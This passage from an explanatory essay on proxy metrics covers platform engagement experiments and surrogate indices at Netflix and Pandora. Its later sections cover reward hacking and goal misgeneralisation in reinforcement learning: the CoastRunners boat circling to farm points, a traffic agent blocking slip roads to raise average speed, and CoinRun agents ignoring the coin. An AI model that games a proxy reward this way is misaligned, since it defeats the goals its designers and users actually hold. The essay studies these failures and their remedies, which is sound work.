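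The best evidence that users themselves had changed comes from their behavior after the experiments ended. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day Bing test, possibly the same one, after which the two groups' sessions per user differed for about three more weeks. In another case, a bug had given people a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered three months later. Both times, the two groups were getting the same service again, so a difference in service could not explain the gap.

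The 30-second measure of success provided some early warning by falling on the first day, when query counts looked healthy. Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict from a frequent user's first three weeks of behaviour whether they would search more or less in the fourth. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clicks and session length were among the most useful predictors, while the number of past sessions was almost useless.

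### Notifications

Notifications are an easy way to increase visits because they can bring people to a site even when there is little for them to see. In Facebook's test, which ran for more than a year, users who received only relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first and more by the end. The initial drop is expected, since fewer notifications prompt fewer visits. The gradual reversal suggests that users also learned, perhaps paying more attention to notifications once they were usually worth opening. Facebook could test this by sending both groups identical notifications and comparing how often they open them.

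Instagram used to choose notifications by predicted click-through rate. That tends to favour people who would have opened the app anyway, and counts their visits as a success. Meta (2022), the owner of both platforms, describes a replacement that estimates the difference a notification makes:

P(visit | do(send)) − P(visit | do(not send)).

Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, so many of the old ones had been adding little.

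A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised gave an example of a proxy that fails without any change in users. A team notices that, in past experiments, changes that raised engagement at seven days also raised it at 60 days. It then starts sending a notification every seven days. Suppose a 1% rise at seven days used to go with a 0.8% rise at 60. If the notifications raise seven-day engagement by 5%, the old relation predicts a 4% rise at 60 days, but the team has given nobody a better reason to stay. A causal diagram drawn beforehand would have shown the problem, because the notifications affect the seven-day measure directly and bypass whatever had made people return.

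### What users say they want

Retention can show that people come back without showing whether they are glad they did. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users to ask them directly. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

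Users wanted to see the tweets the program chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random tweet chosen by the program would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% of the time among political tweets. The program's choices also expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

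The study compared two lists at one moment, so it cannot show change over time. It does show that the same predicted engagement can mean different things for different topics, and a platform can record the topic. Facebook adjusted for topic in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

The highest-ranked posts can be a problem even when no new way of getting engagement has appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was in the top 1% or 2% by reach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how selective one can safely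 be when a proxy's errors include many extreme values. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that picks ten posts out of a thousand is selecting the top 1%, though its proxy may have fewer extreme errors than the calculation assumes.

Meta has recently checked its own signals against surveys, asking Facebook users while they watched short videos how well the current one matched their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that its earlier rules for spotting a match had a precision of only 48.3%, so users disagreed with slightly more than half of the matches. How bad that is depends on how often a random video would match. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another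 group at Meta, propose asking users whether they intend to return, because clicks and likes do not capture this well enough. Instagram's ranking now includes a prediction of whether a user would click "Interested" if asked and a language model's rating of a post's quality, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

Stated preferences are a proxy too. A feed that Milli and colleagues built from the tweets each user rated highest contained less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with the user's politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that ranking by stated preferences could improve young American adults' feeds, but part of its evidence comes from participants designing feeds for imaginary people, which takes more reflection than scrolling. Stated preferences also depend on how the question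 is worded. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get quite different answers.

### The case for engagement signals

People use platforms less when engagement ranking is removed, and the effect lasts. In experiments in 2020, users with mostly chronological feeds spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on chronological timelines since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Staff from several platforms reported that such users were less likely to keep coming back, even after months or years. These results would be hard to explain if clicks and watch time mostly measured clickbait. Most participants in the workshop on long-term evaluation thought reversals like those at Facebook and Bing were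 rare.

In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ordinary feeds also penalized low-quality content, so the difference cannot be attributed to engagement signals alone.

Engagement data are also plentiful. Nearly every visit produces some, while surveys reach a small fraction of users and only a few percent use the settings that control their feed. Platforms can train a model to predict survey answers for everybody else, but one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Sessions per user, the measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommend, is hard to use because running a test for longer barely narrows its confidence interval, so detecting a small effect requires more users.

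Wider harms are even harder to detect. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. In the same year, an employee gave a presentation on the question "Is Ranking Good?" and, according to Gizmodo, reported that ranking had increased time spent on Facebook but fostered worse friendships. Trials that randomise individual users may fail to detect an effect like that, because a friendship also depends on what the other person sees.

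## Two-week measures at Netflix and other platforms

Platforms discover reversals like those at Facebook and Bing only when they keep tests running, so it is unclear how often longer tests would have changed other decisions. Netflix had enough long tests to check this over two months for one kind of change, and its two-week measure mostly led to the same decisions.

### How a surrogate index works

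The measure was a surrogate index, a forecast of a long-run outcome from short-run measures. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe the method, which takes three steps:

1. In old data, fit a model that predicts the outcome Y from the short-run measures S and the recorded inputs X. The old data need not come from an experiment.
2. Run a short experiment and use the model to forecast Y for every user in it.
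3. Subtract the control group's average forecast from the treatment group's.

The index itself is μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], taken from the old data.

Suppose that 90% of a video service's regular viewers still subscribe after six months, compared with 60% of its light viewers. In a two-week test, a new home page raises the share of regular viewers from 50% to 54%. The forecast six-month subscription rate therefore rises by 4 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 1.2 percentage points.

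That forecast depends on full mediation, which here means the new page affects subscriptions only by turning light viewers into regular ones. If the page also irritates enough people that the service loses 1.5 points of subscribers, the true effect is −0.3 points, but the index still gives +1.2.

Viewing and retention must also have no hidden common causes. People with more free time may both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, in which case the 30-point gap overstates the effect of extra viewing. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* that hidden causes can give a forecast the wrong sign even under full mediation. Athey and colleagues combine these two requirements into one assumption, Prentice's criterion.

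The remaining assumption, comparability, is that the pathway has not changed, so P(Y | S, X) is the same in the old data and the new experiment. The mix of users may change, as long as the old data include every kind of user in the experiment. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it. They also prove that researchers can't test these assumptions using only short-run data from the experiment and old data on outcomes.

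If only comparability fails, the error in the forecast is

Σ (old rate for s − true rate for s) × (change in the share of users with s),

where the sum runs over the values of the short-run measure. Suppose that a rival service launches and only 80% of regular viewers now stay, while light viewers stay as often as before. The true effect of the new page is then 4 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.8 points, so the index is 0.4 too high. But if the rival takes ten points off both groups, the gap between them is still 30 points and the forecast of 1.2 is still correct. To reverse the sign, the rival would have to make regular viewers less likely to stay than light ones. A side effect of the page itself can reverse it much more easily, as the irritated subscribers did.

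Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. Researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside to the programme or a control group and followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The gain over the first six quarters alone was 11.7 points, which overstated the nine-year effect because the gain later faded. A surrogate index built from the same six quarters, using a model fitted to people in three other places, put the nine-year effect at 6.1 points.

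Comparability failed a statistical test here. Over the nine years, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 percentage points less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The test was for a constant gap, though, and subtracting the control group's result from the treatment group's cancels such a gap. Without any assumption of comparability, the data would have been consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

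### 200 tests at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, took 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise Netflix for each member. The tests had 1,098 arms, each a version of the service that Netflix compared with a control. The outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over the first 63 days. The index was a weighted sum of the same measure on each of the first 14 days:

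forecast = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄.

The researchers estimated the weights from either the same members' behaviour before the test or a similar test, and the two methods gave similar results. They then compared the decisions Netflix would have made using the index with those it would have made using the direct 63-day measurement, assuming that it launches any change with a significantly positive effect.

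| | Result |
|---|---|
| Same statistical conclusion from the index and the 63-day measurement | about 95% |
| Changes the index would have launched that were significantly beneficial at 63 days (precision) | 79% |
| Changes significantly beneficial at 63 days that the index would have launched (recall) | 65% |
| Changes the index would have launched that were significantly harmful at 63 days | none |

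The index would have caught about 65% of the good changes, but two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many experiments. Netflix would need to run only about 50% more tests (1/0.65 ≈ 1.5) to find as many good changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the faster cycle is probably worth it, if the extra tests take almost no resources and are as likely to succeed as the old ones.

On average, the index was neither too high nor too low. A few forecast errors were larger than expected under a normal distribution. The pathway may have occasionally changed, or the data may just have been noisy.

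The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of arms had no significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have produced 79% agreement. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so it must have disagreed with the 63-day results on at least 7.5% of arms, which limits agreement to 92.5%.

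Precision and recall are more useful because they concern only changes that somebody would have launched. No launched change was significantly harmful, so the 21% of launches counted as errors had no clear effect at 63 days. But the absence of harmful launches is weaker evidence than the total of 1,098 arms suggests. The index was significant, in either direction, in only 13.5% of arms, so it would have led to at most about 148 launches. Even if all 148 were independent, zero harmful launches would be compatible with a true rate of harm of about 2%.

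The design also makes the index more likely to agree with the 63-day result, because the index is an early reading of the same measure and its 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. If a change raises the measure by 1% for those 14 days, its average effect over 63 days is negative only if the effect over the remaining 49 days averages below about −0.29%. A change that did mild but lasting harm after a good start could still count as a success.

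Nine weeks is also short. On social networks, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size (see the previous section). If Netflix's effects grew at that rate, a nine-week average would capture slightly less than half of the final effect.

Full mediation could not strictly have held at Netflix, because a new algorithm still determines what members see on day 40, and that influence does not pass through what they did in the first 14 days. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a version of the index for such lasting changes that includes the treatment itself as well as the short-run measures. The simpler index still worked well enough for most decisions at Netflix, presumably because early effects predicted later ones well.

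### Why an imperfect proxy can beat the real outcome

Some of the disagreements may not have been the index's fault, since the 63-day measurement is also noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, measure the quality of a proxy by the correlation between its estimated effect in a test and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / variation).

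Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, noise is the variance of the error in one test's estimate, and variation is how much the proxy's true effects vary between tests. A larger test reduces the noise but can't improve r.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) uses realistic values to simulate a proxy with r = 0.8. With 1,000 users per group, the formula gives this proxy a quality of 0.78. Measuring the outcome directly in the same test scores only 0.49, because the effects are small and the noise is large. With 20,000 users per group, the proxy rises only to 0.80, while direct measurement reaches 0.93. The two are equal at about 5,500 users per group. Chou therefore recommends combining them, with more weight on the true outcome as tests get larger, and describes applying the method at Netflix.

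A proxy that measures something different from the outcome can be much worse than an early measurement of the outcome itself. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared three candidate proxies across 307 tests of a recommendation system at Google. They scored each candidate by how often it detected the same significant effect as the long-run outcome, minus how often it found the opposite effect, so the best possible score was 1. The best candidate scored 0.61, and a weighted combination scored 0.67. Another candidate scored 0.10, although experts had also considered it relevant to long-run satisfaction and it found significant effects more often than the best candidate did.

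### How often effects reverse

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought reversals were rare, but they highlighted three areas where reversals are more common: signals of content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. A game that presses players to spend can earn more at first and then lose revenue as they leave. At Airbnb, the best price for a night depends on how many days remain before the stay, so a short test covers only part of the time in which a host could sell that night.

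The limited public evidence supports the participants. Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. The Bing test with worse search results does not contradict this, because it raised queries per session while lowering a different measure, sessions per user. Much of the evidence that reversals are rare comes from following a single measure over time, as at Netflix, so it is less useful for judging how often a rise in clicks goes with a fall in retention.

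The experiments that people hear about are also unrepresentative. Participants thought published work over-represents reversals because they make interesting papers. But teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large or clearly bad, and they reserve long tests for their most important changes. Nobody knows which bias is stronger. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce and call for a catalogue of how effects develop over time.

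Participants also generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. An index learned from notification tests could badly mislead a team changing a ranking algorithm, and it can go out of date as notification tests themselves change. Reusing an index therefore relies on the comparability assumption, which Google's method makes explicit by treating each new test as a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail where conditions change a lot.

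At least one participant disagreed, arguing that broad measures can work across classes. Both views may be right if what matters is whether two experiments act through the same mechanism. *A White Box Framework for Estimating Long-Term Experimental Impact via Short-Term Metrics*, by Toh, Zheng and colleagues, builds on this idea at the games platform Roblox by modelling the mechanisms that connect short-run measures to the long-run one. A team can then at least ask whether a new feature affects one of those mechanisms or bypasses them.

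By these standards, Netflix's study was a favourable case. All 200 tests concerned personalisation algorithms, and the proxy was an early reading of the same measure used for the outcome. Participants said that it is often hard to find a better proxy than such a reading, though one isn't always available. A travel site may see few bookings from any one user in two weeks, and a one-week test can't measure monthly users.

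### Pandora's 21 months of advertising

The music service Pandora ran one of the longest public tests of this kind, from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 35 million listeners took part. Pandora randomly assigned them to different levels of advertising, and the groups averaged between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

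More ads reduced listening from the start, so a short test would have shown the right direction but greatly underestimated the size. In the first months, 1% more ads reduced listening hours by about 0.02%. The reduction took 12 to 15 months to level off and had reached 0.07% by the end. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which listening also took over a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months. Effects can also shrink. At Pinterest, a feature called badging raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

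Pandora could multiply early results by three to predict later ones, but only for tests whose results change over time as this one's did. At Pinterest, the same correction would have turned a 7% gain into a forecast of 21%.

Goli and colleagues also asked whether Pandora had needed an experiment. They used standard statistical methods to estimate the effect of ads from ordinary differences between the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose advertising the experiment had not changed.

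| Estimated effect of one more ad per hour | Listening hours | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand by age and region | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same listeners over time | −6.6% | −2.4% |

All four methods overstated the effect on listening hours, and adjusting for more variables made the estimate worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour, so heavy listening is both a cause and an effect of a low ad rate. The observational estimates also suggested that more ads would reduce the number of paying subscribers, but in the experiment each extra ad per hour raised the share who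 paid by about 0.14 percentage points.

These methods estimated the effect of advertising and did not forecast from early behaviour, as a surrogate index does, so Pandora's results are not direct evidence of how well an index would have done. But they cast doubt on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, which any index built from ordinary user data needs. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) relaxes this assumption by using recorded variables that carry information about the hidden cause, much as a rough clickbait filter helped on the news site.

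Even so, a biased index can lead to good decisions. Netflix's index also used ordinary user data, and staff from two organisations told Sigerson and colleagues that effects on their observational indices closely tracked long-run effects. A team deciding whether to launch a feature needs only the right sign and a rough size for the effect, while a team setting the number of ads needs a fairly accurate estimate of how many listeners each ad drives away.

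### Past experiments as instruments

A platform that has run many experiments can use each one as an instrument, a source of random variation in the proxy, to avoid bias from hidden common causes of the proxy and the outcome. Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants in much the same way.

In the video example, regular viewers were 30 percentage points more likely to keep subscribing, which implied that each extra point of regular viewers would raise subscriptions by 0.3 points. Suppose that past tests which raised the share of regular viewers by 4 points raised subscriptions by only 0.4 points, or 0.1 for each point. The new home page should then raise subscriptions by 0.4 points instead of 1.2.

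In practice, most tests barely change either measure, and noise creates a false relation between them. If the treatment group happens to include more enthusiasts, it will do better on both the proxy and the outcome. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulated 1,500 tests in which the true effects had a correlation of only 0.2. The noise had twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The estimated effects should then have a correlation of

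(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

Adding more tests of the same size doesn't help, because each brings the same kind of noise. Bibaut and colleagues solve this by splitting each test's users into separate groups, then estimating the effect on the proxy in one group and the effect on the outcome in another. An unusual number of enthusiasts in the first group doesn't make an unusual number in the second more likely, so the false relation disappears.

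Sigerson and colleagues, citing a 2026 case study by Meta researchers, report that Meta now uses experiments as instruments to predict long-run changes in new experiments. Few platforms can do the same, because a model learned only from experiments needs at least as many long tests as it has short-run measures, and most companies have too few relevant ones.

The past tests must also have affected the outcome mainly through the measured proxies, although Bibaut and colleagues can allow for some effects that bypass them. The new test must still resemble the past ones, which the seven-day notifications in the previous section did not.

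## Game-playing agents: CoinRun and the boat race

A platform may have to wait months to learn whether a proxy has failed. In a computer game, researchers can calculate the outcome exactly, change one rule at a time and repeat the experiment thousands of times, so they can more easily tell whether a proxy failed because the environment changed or because a program found a new way to raise the proxy.

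Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, like the sepsis studies, but here the program, or agent, learns by trial and error instead of from old records. At each step the agent receives the state of the game, such as the image on the screen, and takes an action, such as a jump. The game then moves to a new state and may pay a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward

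r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value. The programmers choose the reward, but nothing in this formula determines what the agent will do in situations that never came up in training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

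CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but they usually ran straight past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal. If the agents had got stuck or died in the new levels, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

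Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but the coin often lies on the agent's way. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent gained the extra 3.6 points by avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent collected the coin more often than that, so seeing the coin may have had some influence on it.

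When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and increasing that share helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' study had two parts, which learned different proxies. A policy chose actions, and a critic estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the policy's training. The critic learned to associate reward with the wall at the end of the level. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got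 there.

### Was it an altered mechanism or an input shift?

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the programmers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that. But the agent learned a faulty proxy, which was reaching the right-hand end of the level. Let S = 1 if the agent reaches that end and Y = 1 if it gets the coin. P(Y = 1 | S = 1) was 1 in training but much lower in the test levels.

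One can call this an altered mechanism, because the researchers replaced the level generator's rule that put the coin at the end. To an analyst who records the walls, pits and enemies in each level but not the coin's position, the levels would look the same as before, but reaching the end would now be associated with a different outcome, so P(Y | S, X) has changed for this analyst.

If the analyst also records the coin's position, the failure is an input shift, because only the mix of coin positions has changed. When the coin is at the end of the level, reaching the end still always means getting the coin. When it is elsewhere, an agent that runs right gets it only by bumping into it, and the same would have been true during training if such a level had come up.

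In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) build their theory on the second reading. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose true reward by pursuing the proxy in it. In their account, goal misgeneralisation can arise when the share of distinguishing levels rises from a small α in training to a large β in use.

The second reading seems better here, because the inputs should be whatever was on record when the proxy came into use, and the coin was on the agent's screen from the start. If the coin had been invisible, no policy could have told the two kinds of level apart, and the first reading would be right. But calling the failure an input shift doesn't make it easy to repair. With α = 0, there are no past random-coin levels to reweight. With α = 2%, an analyst could count each random-coin level fifty times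 to imitate a test set of only such levels, but the agent learned to go for the coin without this reweighting.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is easier to classify, because the rules stayed the same and only the numbers of keys and chests changed between training and testing. The agent collects keys, uses them to open chests and earns a reward for each chest it opens. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

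### The boat that did not finish the race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players are supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained to maximise the score because they assumed the score reflected success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

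Here nobody changed the game between training and testing. The researchers had assumed the pathway

progress along the course → targets hit → score,

with progress also leading to the finish. Circling raised the score without any progress, so it was a new route to the proxy.

Whether circling scores more than racing can depend on a few seconds' difference in how quickly the targets reappear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-minute run along the course hits 40 targets, while a circle in the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three. In two minutes the agent can complete 16 circles and hit 48 targets, 20% more than on the course. If the targets took ten seconds to reappear, circling would hit only 36, and racing would score higher. A designer who knew how quickly the targets reappeared could have calculated this beforehand, but only after recognizing that the agent might circle.

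| | CoinRun | Boat race |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers rewarded | The outcome itself | A proxy, the score |
| What changed | The placing of the coin | Only the agent's behaviour |
| When the failure appeared | After training, in new levels | During training |
| Reward while failing | Low | Higher than human players' |
| What would help | More varied levels | A better reward, or human feedback |

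In practice, the most useful of these differences is the reward each agent earned while failing. Checking the CoinRun agent's reward in the test levels would have revealed a problem, whereas the boat's score looked like a success. More varied race courses might not have helped the boat if circling still earned more reward than finishing on each of them. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players or letting people rate its behaviour, and thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

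### How often more optimisation does harm

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems doing things their makers did not expect. They argue that today's large models, trained on internet-scale data, still fail in these ways and can make the failures worse. But people remember and share these stories because they are surprising, so a collection of them cannot show how often a proxy fails.

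Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often proxies fail in small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid or moving through a branching tree. These problems have at most a few hundred states, so the researchers could calculate the true reward of any policy. For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random. They used the first as the true reward and mixed it with the second in varying proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They then trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure λ, from nearly random behaviour up to the best possible policy for that proxy.

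They scaled the true reward J so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The harm from too much optimisation is then

drop = (highest J at any pressure) − (J at full pressure).

A drop of 0.2 means the agent would have earned an extra fifth of the available range if training had stopped at the right moment.

Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but this distance explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no detectable difference.

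The 19.3% rate has a known denominator, but it doesn't carry over directly to practice. The researchers chose the proxies at random, whereas a designer picks one for a reason, and the ten proxies from each pair of rewards are not independent cases. The figure includes even small drops, which were most of them, but it excludes every proxy that levelled off at a poor result without falling. The share of proxies that led to a worse policy than the true reward would have is therefore probably much higher.

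### Why the true reward turns down

Nothing in these problems changes during training except the policy. The explanation of Karwowski and colleagues begins with how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies, written η(s, a), determine the policy's total reward:

J = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. This has the same form as the reweighting formula for the news site, with a fixed rate for each kind of case and changing shares. Someone who knew the true reward of every action in every state could therefore predict a drop exactly. A designer who is using a proxy usually doesn't know those rewards.

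The possible frequencies form a solid with flat sides because the agent has limited time. Training first moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a side, it has to move along that side, which can take it away from the true goal.

A hypothetical cleaning robot can work for up to eight hours. A camera-based proxy reward gives it 3 points for each hour spent on visible surfaces and 1 point for each hour spent behind the furniture. To the owner, an hour on visible surfaces is actually worth 1 point and an hour behind the furniture is worth 3. Training raises the proxy fastest by adding three hours of visible work for each hour of hidden work.

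| Visible hours | Hidden hours | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 8 |

While the robot has spare time, doing more of both kinds of work raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once its eight hours are full, it can raise the proxy only by replacing hidden work with visible work, which lowers the true reward from 12 to 8.

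Whether this happens depends on angles. Drawn as arrows, the proxy (3, 1) and the true reward (1, 3) are 53° apart, and the proxy is 27° from the perpendicular to the eight-hour limit. The true reward falls because the first angle is larger than the second. If the owner's true values were 2 and 1, the true reward would be only 8° from the proxy and would rise from 14 to 16 in the last step. As training goes on, the remaining directions raise the proxy more slowly, and a drop in the true reward becomes more likely.

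This leads to a rule for stopping early. A designer who can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward should stop when

(proxy gained) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

The robot's proxy has a length of √10 ≈ 3.16. Up to the time limit, the proxy reward rises by 3.16 points per unit of distance. Along the limit, it rises by only 4/√8 ≈ 1.41. This is below the threshold for θ = 53°, which is 0.8 × 3.16 ≈ 2.53, so training stops at 6 and 2 hours, where the true reward is highest.

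In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. It loses this much because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ. If the robot's owner really had values of 2 and 1 but could only be sure that the angle was below 53°, the rule would stop at 14 and miss the 16. Losses also varied widely. In problems with random transitions the mean loss was about 10%, but the median was close to 0.1%. The guarantee against drops no longer holds if θ is set too low.

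### Proxies that hold for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. They formalise this using a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

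The first half of the definition excludes reward functions that were never related to the goal, and the second sets a threshold for harm, so a merely mediocre policy doesn't count. The boat's score would probably qualify as a correlated proxy if human players are the reference, since most of them try to finish the race.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, including a language model trained on learned preference scores. In a traffic simulator, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. The trained policy used the cars it controlled to block the slip roads onto the motorway. This raised the average speed by keeping motorway traffic flowing freely, but the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely. In all five settings, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone did harm. These results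 don't show how often proxies fail in general, because the researchers took most of the settings from earlier work on reward hacking.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations, relative to the reference policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's frequencies have moved from the reference policy's, and it grows very quickly when the new policy does something the reference policy rarely did. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gains one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

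Suppose human players circle in the lagoon 1% of the time and the agent circles half the time. Then χ² is about 24, and the proxy would have to gain nearly three standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If the reference policy never circles, the formula gives no guarantee.

| True reward | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
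|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These figures use the penalty strength that worked best in each setting. In traffic and insulin dosing, the penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation the figure was only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the reference policy.

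A common penalty compares the actions that the two policies would choose in the same state. This did not work for insulin, because a slightly lower dose each time counts as a small change but eventually leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares how often each state occurs under the two policies does detect this shift.

### Work on learned goals since 2025

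Early studies of goal misgeneralisation mostly showed that it could happen. More recent ones investigate when it happens, how to prevent it and how to predict which goal an agent will learn.

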